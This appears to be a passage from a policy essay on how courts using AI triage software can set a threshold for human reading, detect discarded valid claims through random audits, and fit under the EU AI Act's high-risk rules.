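The cut-off follows from a short calculation. Call the chance that a filing is valid *p*, the cost of reading it *c*, and the cost of missing a valid claim *M*. Reading the filing costs *c* whatever it turns out to contain. Leaving it unread costs nothing if it has no merit and *M* if it is valid, which averages out at *p* × *M*. Reading is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than *c*, or:

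*p* > *c* / *M*

If missing one valid claim is as bad as reading 50 invalid ones, the court should read any filing with more than a 1 in 50 (2%) chance of being valid.

Doctors reason the same way. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor should order a biopsy when the patient's risk is above 10%. A court with a 2% threshold is willing to read up to 50 filings to find one valid claim.

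The formula assumes that a reader always recognises a valid claim. If readers recognise only four in five, each reading is worth less and the threshold rises to 2.5%. The formula also assumes that the software's probabilities are right, a stricter requirement than ranking the filings correctly. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but gives a man with a 40% risk a prediction of 4%. A court that retrains its software on its own unread rejections will also tend to get probabilities that are too low.

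### The average that hid the handwritten filings

In the invented court, 100 of the 7,000 discarded filings (1.4%) are valid. That is below the 2% threshold, so the court seems right to leave all 7,000 unread.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the discarded filings are handwritten and that they contain 70 of the 100 missed claims. Their chance of being valid is 3.5%, so the court should read them. The other 5,000 contain 30 valid claims, or 0.6%, and fall well below the threshold. Counting each miss as 50 readings gives the full cost of each policy:

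| What the staff read | Filings read | Valid claims missed | Total cost, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 25,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The software's 3,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 8,000 |
| The software's 3,000 and the handwritten filings | 5,000 | 30 | 6,500 |

The figure of 50 is debatable, but the court doesn't need to settle it exactly. The last policy has the lowest total burden of the four whenever a miss counts as much as about 29 to 167 readings. Reading everything would be justified only if the figure were higher than about 167.

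The best policy calls for reading 5,000 filings, but this court can read only 3,000. At ten minutes each, the 2,000 handwritten filings would take one clerk a little over eight weeks and would save 70 valid claims, so the court can ask its funders for that specific amount of staff time. If no money comes, the court can still change which 3,000 filings its staff read. If the last 1,000 filings on the software's list contain only 15 valid claims, reading 1,000 of the handwritten ones instead would find about 35, a gain of 20 claims for no extra work.

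Misses cluster like this in real data. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee decisions, used a text filter to select relevant court rulings. A manual check of 50 excluded rulings found one that belonged in the study. Further checks suggested that the filter was missing 5% to 7% of the refugee rulings, and that nearly all the missed rulings were from 2006 to 2016. Judges in those years often did not name the tribunal division whose decision they were reviewing, and the filter searched for that name. Nobody lost a claim, since the rulings were only research data, but few people would have thought in advance to check that group.

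A court can use the share of valid claims in a discarded group to decide whether to read the group. To check whether the software treats people equally, the court needs each group's miss rate, the share of its valid claims that the software discarded. If 100 of the court's 500 valid claims were handwritten, the software missed 70% of those and only 7.5% of the other 400, a difference that the overall miss rate of 20% doesn't show.

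The two measures sometimes conflict. Suppose 1,000 of the remaining 5,000 discarded filings are in Spanish and four of them are valid claims. Because only 0.4% are valid, they are not worth reading under the 2% threshold, even though the software has discarded every valid claim in Spanish. The threshold keeps the total cost down but does not account for who bears it. A court that wants to treat these claimants fairly therefore also needs a limit on the miss rate for any one group, and must repair the software or read the group's filings when the rate exceeds that limit.

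### Who decides what a miss costs?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The US Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. These cover most of what matters in AI triage, and correspond roughly to the harm of discarding a valid claim, the chance that a filing is valid, and the work of reading it.

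The Court decided that he was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. One reason was that a claimant who later won would get all the back pay, so the harm was the delay. The Court contrasted this with an earlier welfare case, in which stopping the payments could leave people with nothing to live on while they waited. Wrongly denying the same sum can therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on whether the court can correct the error later and what happens to the person in the meantime.

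The threshold varies widely with the stakes, as some rough prices show. Suppose ten minutes of reading costs a court $10. If wrongly losing a dispute over a parking ticket costs $60, the threshold is $10 divided by $60, or about 17%. A habeas petition asks a court to free someone from unlawful custody. If a year of wrongful imprisonment counts as a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 0.02%, or one filing in 5,000. No court has software that can reliably estimate that a petition's chances are below that, so in practice a person has to read every petition.

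Money alone is a poor measure. Charles Ray Johnson, the South Dakota hotel worker, was about $293 short of the state minimum wage. At these prices, that would pay for 29 readings, so the threshold for reading a claim like his would be 3.4%. A court that counted only dollars would read the claims of low-paid people less often than those of people with more to lose. If each miss cost as much as six readings, the cheapest policy for the invented court of 10,000 filings would be to read nothing.

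Discarding a valid claim can also harm people other than the claimant. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) analyses when a legal system should end a case early or let it continue. The main benefit of continuing is that the prospect of liability deters harmful conduct. The drawbacks are the expense of the proceedings and the harmless conduct that people give up for fear of being sued. An employer who learns that nobody reads wage claims has less reason to pay wages in full, so a missed claim can harm workers who never sued.

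Kaplow also finds that when a later stage is too strict, it can be optimal to make the earlier stages stricter as well. Applied to triage, this can reward a court for its own bad decisions. If a court's judges wrongly dismiss most thinly written complaints, reading those complaints seldom helps anyone, so the calculation favours reading fewer of them. To avoid this, the loss assigned to a missed valid claim should reflect what the claim is worth under the law, not what the claimant would probably have got from that court.

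Kaplow leaves the weighing of his factors to legal decision-makers because the factors vary so much between fields of law and between cases. A triage system needs someone to turn that judgment into a number beforehand. Court managers are especially poorly placed to choose it alone, because they pay for every reading and never see the valid claims that were discarded. The vendor's default setting is no better. A patient deciding on a biopsy bears both the pain of the procedure and the risk of the cancer, but a claimant bears only the harm of having a valid claim discarded. Judges or legislators should therefore set the number for each type of claim and publish it, after hearing from groups that represent tenants, workers and prisoners.

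### Must a person read every claim?

Some people would reject the whole calculation. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the *Eldridge* test for emphasising technique over questions of value. On one such view, a court owes every claimant a hearing, even if the result would probably be correct without one. There is also a practical objection, which is that a person reading hopeless-looking petitions may notice one that deserves to change the law, as Clarence Gideon's did, while a system based on past results would score that petition near zero.

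A court of moderate size could reasonably be asked to read every filing. The invented court would have to read 7,000 more, which at ten minutes each is about 29 weeks' work for one clerk. It would recover one valid claim for every 70 filings read, which is worthwhile if missing a valid claim is considered as bad as spending 100 readings, but not if it is considered only as bad as spending 50. Colombia's Constitutional Court receives thousands of new cases a day and could not read them all on any plausible budget.

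Defenders of triage reply that courts without the money will read everything badly. The invented court's staff have 500 hours to read 10,000 filings, or three minutes each. If they recognise 70% of valid claims at that speed, the court misses 150 of them, compared with the software's 100. Hurried reading beats the software only if readers catch more than 80%. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) makes the general point that human decisions are also a black box, shaped by bias, laziness and error, and that critics should try to minimise the danger whether it comes from a person or a machine.

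Hurried reviewers can miss serious defects, as debt cases in Los Angeles suggest. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. Out of 92 randomly chosen requests, the court rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, and these errors harmed the debtors.

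The same team randomly assigned 66 law students to review requests with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages in the file that supported it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

When checking for defects that should bar judgment entirely, students without the assistant wrongly rejected 18% of the sound requests, while students with it wrongly rejected 9%. The assistant halved this error, which is very similar to missing a valid claim. It made little difference to how many defective requests the students caught: nine out of eleven with it and eight without. The students sometimes accepted the assistant's errors, but they caught most of them.

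This is good evidence for using AI to help people read files, but weaker evidence for letting it decide which files they read, because the students opened every file and had up to ten minutes for each. They were also new to the work, so experienced staff might gain less.

#### The middle position

The law professors Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer take a position between these two on human rights courts. In Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025), they support software that makes recommendations people are free to accept, reject or modify, but they oppose full automation.

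An abstract in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Seminars* supports using AI to digitise papers, apply fixed rules such as time limits when a court registers a case, group similar complaints, and make "straightforward recommendations" on inadmissibility. It opposes using AI to predict whether a state has violated a treaty. It places summaries, translations and suggested precedents in between, to be weighed against the risk of bias.

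In a talk printed in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), Fikfak said that AI should not decide whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded" or "sufficiently substantiated". Those decisions involve a great deal of discretion, and the Pia Deleuran case suggests that a misunderstanding there can end an application for good. Predictions may also reflect which cases were in the sample. In the 2016 experiment that predicted the Strasbourg court's judgments, the word "Ukraine" counted towards a finding of a violation of the ban on torture and ill-treatment, even though the court had found violations in 87% of such cases against Ukraine, compared with 90% for Russia and 94% for Romania. Fikfak (2021) suspects that the sample contained too many Ukrainian cases.

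The weak point in the middle position is the human reviewer, who is free to reject the AI's recommendation. Fikfak herself told the Council of Europe that people can hardly supervise AI recommendations, since they tend to follow them blindly or dismiss good ones. To address this, Fikfak and Helfer want a public review before a court adopts a tool, and Fikfak adds experiments on how staff use it and how their use affects whether applications succeed. After adoption, the court would keep monitoring the tool and tell each applicant whether the court followed the software's recommendation. The Los Angeles study is the sort of experiment they have in mind, and its results are more encouraging than Fikfak's account of supervision, probably because the students could check each recommendation against a quoted passage.

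She is also wary of a right to opt out of automation, which some scholars favour. It would force a court to run separate tracks for reviewing claims, which would use up much of the time the software saved.

Together, these arguments support some limits on what a court hands over to AI. Each has a weakness the court has to plan for.

### Software may move a claim up, but not down

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested an AI score for scientific manuscripts against peer reviewers' ratings. It recommends the score only for "prioritization for human attention, not rejection". Used that way, a low score prompts a person to take another look at the manuscript, so wrongly giving a strong paper a low score wastes some reading time. If a court sends low-scoring claims to the back of the queue, the same mistake may mean that no one ever reads a valid claim.

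Under an "up only" rule, software may move an urgent filing forward, and all other filings stay in order of arrival. If the software misses an eviction scheduled for next week, the tenant is no worse off than before the court had the software.

The obvious objection is that moving some claims up makes the others wait longer. In the earlier example, the office could read 80 of its 100 weekly filings, and the wait after 40 weeks was ten weeks. If the software brings forward 20 filings a week, staff can read only 60 of the others, and the wait for an ordinary filing grows to about 13 weeks. If it brings forward 80 a week, staff never reach the ordinary filings.

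A court can prevent this by reserving part of its reading time for the oldest filings and setting a deadline for someone to open each filing. The Strasbourg court has faced a version of the problem without AI. Since 2015 its staff have been allowed to deal with newly arrived repetitive cases before older ones of the same kind, which keeps new cases moving but makes people already waiting wait longer.

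Reserved time is not enough for a court that is badly short of staff. A court that receives 10,000 filings a year and can read only 3,000 would be 7,000 behind after the first year, and someone who filed at the end of that year would wait more than two years. Such a court needs to add readers or decide openly which claims to leave unread.

The limit also applies to routing. The Strasbourg court's registry is building a platform that will send each new application to a single judge, a committee or a chamber of seven judges, and it expects to automate part of this soon with AI tools. A single judge can only dispose of a case or pass it on, so sending an application there downgrades it. Software could safely suggest that an application deserves a committee, but a lawyer who has read the file should make any decision to send it to a single judge.

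### Software may flag a defect, but not reject for it

Software is good at noticing a missing signature, an unpaid fee or a citation it cannot find, but whether such a defect should block a claim is a separate question. Laurent Pettiti, who spoke for the French bar at the same Council of Europe meeting, recalled *Xavier Lucas*, a 2022 judgment against France. The European Court of Human Rights held that insisting on electronic filing could violate the right to a fair trial when it amounted to excessive formalism.

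A missed deadline is the hardest test because it looks like plain arithmetic but depends on facts that the filing may not contain. Fikfak and Helfer include time limits among the rules a program can apply. Teresa Boyle's limit, however, is two or three years, depending on whether her employer broke the law wilfully. A program could correctly count two years and a week and still be wrong to treat her claim as late. It should report the date and leave a person to ask about the missing facts.

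Flags take time to check, and how the software presents them matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A flag should therefore point to the relevant page. It should also stay with the filing for the next reader, because if flagged filings go into a separate stack that nobody reads, they are effectively discarded.

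### Software may reject only what is reversible and checked

Some rejections do little harm. A program could return a blank form, a second copy of the same complaint, or a filing meant for another office, provided that the claimant can correct it and keep the original filing date. If the original date is lost, a correction that arrives a month later may miss the deadline. People also have to read a sample of these rejections, or nobody will know if the program starts treating amended complaints as duplicates.

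By this test, the Strasbourg court should not let software reject anything on the merits, because its applicants cannot appeal. In other courts, a rejection that can formally be reversed becomes final in practice when the claimant doesn't answer the court's letter, so the court has to count how many claimants respond.

The invented court still has 5,000 discarded filings, each with a 0.6% chance of being valid, which is below the threshold for reading them. If they are parking disputes or something equally minor, the court could leave them unread, tell each claimant so, and have a person read the filing of anyone who asks. Suppose one claimant in ten asks, including half of the 30 with valid claims. The staff would read 500 more filings and find 15 valid ones. That 3% rate is above the threshold because people who ask are more likely to have a valid claim. This would take much less work than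 the separate tracks that worry Fikfak, since only those who ask use it.

The other 15 would still lose valid claims. That may be tolerable for a parking ticket but not for a habeas petition, because a court that corrects its mistake a year later cannot give back the year the prisoner spent in custody. A person should therefore do the first reading of every habeas petition.

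## How can anyone count the valid claims that were discarded?

In the invented court, 100 of the 7,000 discarded filings were valid, but a real court would not know that. It would see only that the software passed 3,000 filings to staff and that staff let 400 go forward. Its records would look much the same whether the software had missed 5 valid claims or 500.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Counting discarded valid claims is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being studied determine which cases get a known outcome, or "label." *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. The court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can check whether a program would have been right to release someone the judge kept in jail.

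*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how the bail researchers partly got round this by using differences between judges. Courts assign many cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 70. The program picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and researchers treat them as if they had been jailed. The outcomes of the other 70 are known, so researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 70.

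A court could compare lenient and strict clerks in this way. But one program screens every filing by the same standard, so there is no lenient screener whose decisions would show what it missed.

Another approach is to treat the judgment of experienced staff as the right answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a careful version. Where experts consistently reject a kind of case, the software is trained on their decisions as if they were correct, and elsewhere it learns from real outcomes. This works if experts' consistent decisions are usually right. In Louisiana's Fifth Circuit, a staff director denied thousands of petitions with perfect consistency, and this method would have recorded all of them as meritless. A vendor's figure for agreement with past staff decisions has the same flaw, because it counts repeated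 staff errors as correct.

Staff may also know things that aren't in the file, for instance from speaking to the claimant at the counter. Ignoring such unrecorded information makes evaluations of software misleading, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

Courts have a big advantage over the bail researchers. Nobody can go back and release a jailed defendant to see what would have happened, but a court still has its discarded filings, so a careful person can read them to find out whether the claims were valid. Reading all 7,000 isn't practical, but the court can read a random sample.

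### What lawyers learned from checking their own discards

Lawyers already do something similar. In a big lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and there may be millions, so lawyers use software to choose which ones people will read. To check the software, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected, which they call an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, calls the rejected documents the "discard pile".

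Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unread documents that are relevant, and recall as the share of all relevant documents that the review found. In the invented court, elusion is 1.4% and recall is 80%, so the miss rate is 20%.

Judges have accepted these tests and sometimes required them. In a 2023 patent dispute over a cooling fan worn round the neck, an order excerpted by FindLaw required one company to sample the emails its search terms had not picked out. The most useful model for courts is a magistrate judge's 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. A company that used software to review documents had to draw random samples of 2,000 documents the software had excluded, 500 that people had read and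 rejected, and 500 marked relevant. A lawyer who knew the case then read all 3,000, shuffled together, without knowing which group any document came from. The other side received the results and a copy of every relevant document the original review had missed, except privileged ones.

Under that order, recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also had to consider what kind of documents the review had missed. The invented court's software would reach the top of that range. However, a missed email may repeat information found in twenty others, whereas every missed claim belongs to a different person. Courts should therefore use the order's design and set a higher recall threshold.

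ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the test can make recall look too high because sampling only the discard pile leaves out relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected. If the invented court's staff wrongly turned down 40 of the 400 valid claims that reached them, the court would lose 140 valid claims in all, but a sample of the discards would point to only 100. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to checking only the software and exempting human review. It also argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately a sample can measure recall.

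The elusion rate also means little by itself. If the software had sent staff only 20 valid claims instead of 400 and still missed 100, the elusion rate would stay at 1.4%, but the miss rate would be 83%. *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide from the review software company Relativity, recommends measuring recall as well, partly because regulators often ask for it.

Lewis and colleagues point out the subtler mistake of testing repeatedly and stopping the first time the result looks good enough. On average, true recall at that point is lower than the estimate. A court could make a similar mistake by drawing new samples until one contained no valid claims.

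As of January 2021, no recognised body had set standards for what counts as an acceptable result, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021). Lawyers instead habitually read a sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation" and traces it to the sample needed to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the discarded documents are relevant. If 1.4% were relevant, the same sample would give a margin of about half a percentage point.

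### How many filings to read

If 1 in 70 discarded filings is valid, the chance that a randomly drawn one has no merit is 69/70. The chance that 100 in a row have no merit is about (69/70)^100, or 24%. The table gives this chance for several samples from the invented court, with a slight correction because no filing is drawn twice.

| Sample | Valid claims in the group | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
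| 100 of all 7,000 discards | 100 | 24% |
| 300 of all 7,000 discards | 100 | 1% |
| 100 of the 2,000 handwritten discards | 70 | 3% |
| 100 of the 1,000 Spanish discards | 4 | 66% |
| 300 of the 1,000 Spanish discards | 4 | 24% |

Even though the software misses a fifth of all valid claims, a court that reads 100 discarded filings would therefore find no valid ones about one time in four, and could wrongly announce that the software is safe. If the court drew a new 100 each time it found a valid claim, it would have a 74% chance of drawing a sample with none within five tries.

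A sample of discarded filings can contain no valid claims even when the pile does. By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* filings contains no valid claim, the true share in the pile could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the share *p* at which a sample of *n* filings would have a 5% chance of containing no valid claim. That happens when (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* makes *n* × *p* about 3. If 300 sampled filings contain no valid claim, the share could be as high as 1%, or 70 missed claims in a pile of 7,000. With 400 valid claims found, the miss rate could then be as high as 15% (70 of 470).

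The estimate is also uncertain when a sample contains a few valid claims. The invented court should expect to find about four in a sample of 300. Finding four would suggest that the software missed about 93 valid claims, but the true number could plausibly be from 25 to 237, which puts the miss rate between 6% and 37%. A court should publish that range along with the estimate.

The number of discarded filings hardly affects how large a sample is needed. If there were 700,000 with the same share of valid claims, a sample of 300 would still contain no valid claims about 1% of the time. Large courts can therefore spend much less on audits per filing received. Lewis and colleagues found that, in document review, larger samples nearly always lower the total cost, because reviewers with a small sample have to read far more documents than necessary to be sure of reaching their target.

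Sampling works well for the handwritten filings because the misses cluster there, but poorly for the Spanish ones, which include only four valid claims. A better test for a small group is to take valid claims that staff have already found, have a person translate them into Spanish, and see whether the software still forwards them. If it forwarded 400 in English and rejects 300 of the same claims in Spanish, that shows the problem without a random sample. Translations are tidier than what people write themselves, though, so passing this test is weaker evidence that the software handles Spanish claims well than failing it is that the software doesn't.

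### The agencies that already count

None of the court systems described earlier reports an audit of this kind. The nearest working example comes from unemployment benefits in the United States, where the denials under audit are official decisions, by people or computers. Since August 2001, states have drawn weekly random samples of the claims they denied, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators check the facts afresh, using information from workers, employers and others. Each state samples 150 denials a year of each of three kinds. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports the results for 2023:

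| Reason for denial | Estimated denials | Audited | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past earnings | 1.43 million | 7,469 | 11.3% |
| How the job ended | 1.41 million | 7,719 | 11.1% |
| Continuing rules, such as looking for work | 3.30 million | 7,726 | 12.9% |

Multiplying these gives about 743,000 improper denials in a year. Some of the workers denied would have received no money anyway, because another rule disqualified them or they hadn't claimed the weeks in question.

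Successful appeals are an unreliable measure of wrongful denials. According to O'Rourke, a report by California's Legislative Analyst's Office found that half of the state's appealed decisions were reversed, while the random audit estimated that 23% to 36% of its denials were improper, depending on the kind of denial. People who appeal are more likely to have been wronged, so their success rate overstates the error rate. But many wronged people never appeal, so counting successful appeals misses their cases.

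The state could not have detected 45% of the errors in denials over past earnings, even by following its normal procedure. Errors also clustered, as they do in the invented court. About 7% of the earnings denials were cases that the state had looked at again without counting the worker's more recent or older wages. More than half of those were improper, accounting for over a third of all improper earnings denials.

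The audit has weaknesses that a court should avoid. Investigators check only the issue on which the state denied the claim, and they did not interview the worker in 41% to 56% of the cases audited for 2024, depending on the kind of case. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B* limits the sample to formal, documented denials. If a court adopted the same limit, its audit would leave out every filing that sits unread without a decision, and those filings most need checking.

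An error found too late may also be impossible to fix. States could not correct about one in six improper denials, which O'Rourke attributes to rules that make old decisions final. Georgia could not correct about three-quarters of its improper denials over past earnings.

Food aid (SNAP) has a similar audit, since federal rules require states to sample "negative" cases (denials and cut-offs) as well as active ones. But the error rate can't be used to count the eligible people who went without food aid, because the USDA, which runs the programme, includes errors in procedure, notice and timing as well as in the decision itself. In New Mexico, an unclear notice makes a case an error even if the denial was correct, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, reports a national error rate of 43.8% for fiscal 2024 but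 treats it as the share of people wrongly denied or cut off.

The count also leaves out some wrongful denials. FRAC points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records the denial as proper. A court would hide the same kind of error if it let software close the cases of people who didn't answer its letters.

The food-aid system also shows why the results need consequences. The federal government penalises states for paying wrong amounts, and from 2027 states with high payment error rates will also have to cover part of the cost of benefits. As FRAC notes, a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. In 2018 Congress ended the bonuses that rewarded states for good access.

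### Readers who disagree, and readers with a stake

An audit's accuracy depends on its readers. If a reader wrongly calls 1 in 100 meritless filings valid, a sample of 300 will produce about three false positives in addition to the four valid claims. The estimate of missed claims would rise from 93 to 163, and the reader's mistakes would be attributed to the software. A reader who skims would overlook valid claims, making the estimate too low.

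Two people should read each filing separately, and the court should publish how often they agreed on the filings that at least one of them thought valid. Overall agreement would be misleading because most filings are obviously hopeless. If both readers call the same four of 300 filings valid, and each picks three others that the other reader rejects, they agree on 294 filings, or 98%, but on only four of the ten that either thought valid. Counting only those four as valid gives a miss rate of 19%, and counting all ten gives 37%. The court should publish both rates. It should also let the disputed claims go forward, since a judge can still dismiss them later.

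Readers who know that every filing they are given was discarded will expect to find no valid claims. Mixing in filings that staff had already read, as in the chicken case, prevents this. It also tests the readers, who should recognise most of the claims that staff let through.

Independent review is harder to arrange. The Louisiana judges who reviewed their own court's denials had reasons not to find serious errors, and so does a clerk whose manager bought the software. The unemployment audit is partly independent. States employ the investigators, but the federal government sets the method, checks the results against its own database and publishes them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires 95% confidence intervals, and a footnote when a state skipped weeks or fell short of its sample. The chicken case had a stronger safeguard because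 the missed documents were shown to the opponent, who had good reason to complain. A court could do something similar by giving a legal aid organisation the sampled filings with the names removed.

Error rates also change over time. In New Mexico, the rate of improper denials over past earnings peaked at 52.6% in 2019 and fell to 15.8% by 2023. In Massachusetts, the rate of improper denials over how a job ended rose from 14% to 26% in one year. Software can go wrong faster. O'Rourke cites a computer system in Michigan that falsely accused workers of fraud and had a 93% error rate in its first two years. If independent investigators had checked ten of its decisions at random in the first week, they would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

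### A rule that a court could adopt

A court, or the ministry that funds it, could adopt the following rule:

1. The audit covers every filing that no person has opened within 60 days, and every rejection that staff made from the software's summary or recommendation alone. It applies whether or not anyone issued a decision.
2. Each week a body outside the court draws filings at random. Over a year it draws at least 100 from each group that the court has named in advance, such as handwritten filings or those in another language, and 300 from the rest of the pile. It mixes in 100 filings that staff have read, half of which staff let go forward.
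3. Two lawyers who do not work for the court read each filing without seeing its score, the software's summary or each other's answer. A third lawyer settles disagreements.
4. The court reopens every claim that the lawyers find valid, keeps its original filing date whatever its usual rules on final decisions, and looks for other discards that share the same fault.
5. Every three months the court publishes the past year's figures: the size of the pile, the sample, the valid claims found, the readers' agreement, the estimated miss rate with its range, any weeks without a sample, and what happened to the reopened claims.
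6. If the estimated miss rate is above 10%, or if two or more of the 100 filings from any one group are valid, the court has 90 days to fix the software or have staff read the group where the misses are.
7. If the miss rate is higher than staff would have without the software, the court stops using it to set filings aside.
8. A new version of the software starts a new count, and the outside body completes a full year's sample within three months.

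An estimate above the 10% limit is reason enough to repair the software but not to switch it off, because the result may be due to chance. The invented court's software, which misses 20% of valid claims, would exceed that limit in about nine years out of ten, but a program that missed only 5% would also exceed it in about one year out of ten.

Switching off the triage system could cause the hypothetical court to miss more valid claims, because its staff would miss 30% of them if they had to hurry through every filing. That court should switch the system off if the system misses 30% or more of valid claims. Another court would have to measure its own figure by giving staff a test set of filings and the time they would have without the system.

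The audit would take about 200 hours a year in the invented court. Its sample has 600 filings: 100 handwritten, 100 in Spanish, 100 that staff had already read and 300 others. Two lawyers would each spend ten minutes reading every filing, and the third lawyer's work would add a few hours. The total equals 40% of the 500 hours that the court's staff spend reading filings. In a court with ten times as many filings, the same sample would equal 4% of staff reading time. Small courts that use the same software for similar cases could share one audit.

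Without the audit, nobody would know to read the handwritten discards. The strongest objection to it is that the same hours could be spent helping claimants directly. The sample would turn up only about six valid claims, whereas 333 hours spent reading the handwritten discards would find all 70. After a few years of steady results, the court could shrink the sample and spend the saved time reading discarded claims.

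Two hundred hours is far less than the states spend. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009) estimates 10.09 hours for each investigation, so 450 denials would take a state about 4,500 hours a year. Investigators spend much of that time checking facts with employers and workers. A court's readers would mostly judge the written claim, so they would miss a valid claim whose writer left out the fact that makes it valid. Phoning a few dozen claimants from the sample would show how often that happens.

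## What notice, reasons and appeal is a person owed?

An audit helps the people whose filings it samples. In the invented court, the yearly sample would include about six of the 100 valid claims that the software discarded. Unless the audit uncovers a fault that also affected the other claims, the people who filed them have to request a human reading themselves, and they can only do that if they know nobody has read their claim.

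The law usually gives people notice, reasons and an appeal when an authority decides something about them. But nobody has ruled on a filing that sits at the bottom of a ranked queue. The filer's rights therefore depend largely on whether a score or ranking can count as a decision, or whether the law also protects people whose filings a court never reaches.

### Court software under the EU's AI Act

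The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" such as anonymising judgments, and requires that a human make the final decision.

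Sorting claims could fall on either side of that line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, go some way towards settling the question. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow the final version. Applied to the five jobs that courts give to sorting software, the draft comes out roughly like this:

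| Job | Treatment in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Checking form | Outside the class or exempt (verifying that the fee was paid, flagging an incomplete form) |
| Classifying by subject | Exempt |
| Ranking by urgency | No court example, but a score or ranking is unlikely to qualify as a "narrow procedural task" |
| Summarising | Likely to be high-risk if the software identifies the legal points |
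| Recommending rejection as inadmissible | High-risk, apart from purely technical checks |

The last row holds even if court staff review every recommendation. Most courts that use sorting software defend it by pointing out that a person decides, but under the European Commission's draft *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the high-risk class depends on what the software is for, so a provider cannot escape it by adding a human reviewer.

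Providers can also decide for themselves that an otherwise high-risk system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves work that a person has finished, or detects departures from past decisions. They cannot exempt a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour. Lowering a claim's score because the claimant has sued often before would probably count as profiling.

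The Commission also treats combined tools as one system. Its draft describes software that groups similar claims, finds past rulings and suggests text for the judgment, which is close to what the two German court tools, OLGA and Frauke, would do if someone joined them. Grouping claims would be exempt on its own, but the combined system is high-risk. The same reasoning would apply to the software that misread Teresa Boyle's complaint. Filing the complaint under "discrimination" is exempt, but applying the rules for discrimination claims and recommending dismissal is not, and the two steps count together. If the software only labelled the complaint and a clerk applied the wrong rules because of that label, the software would still be exempt.

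Ranking by urgency is the biggest gap. A vendor could argue that an urgency score does not help a judge interpret anything and is closer to assigning cases by workload, which the Commission treats as ancillary. The draft's example of software that organises visa files offers a good reply. That software stays exempt only if it does not rank files in a way that evaluates them, filter out documents or hide them. A court queue that leaves the lowest-scoring filings unopened hides whole claims. The Commission could close the gap by adding the court queue as an example in the final text.

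#### Dates that moved

Little of this binds a court yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include courts. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

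A system already in use when the high-risk rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs triage software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it.

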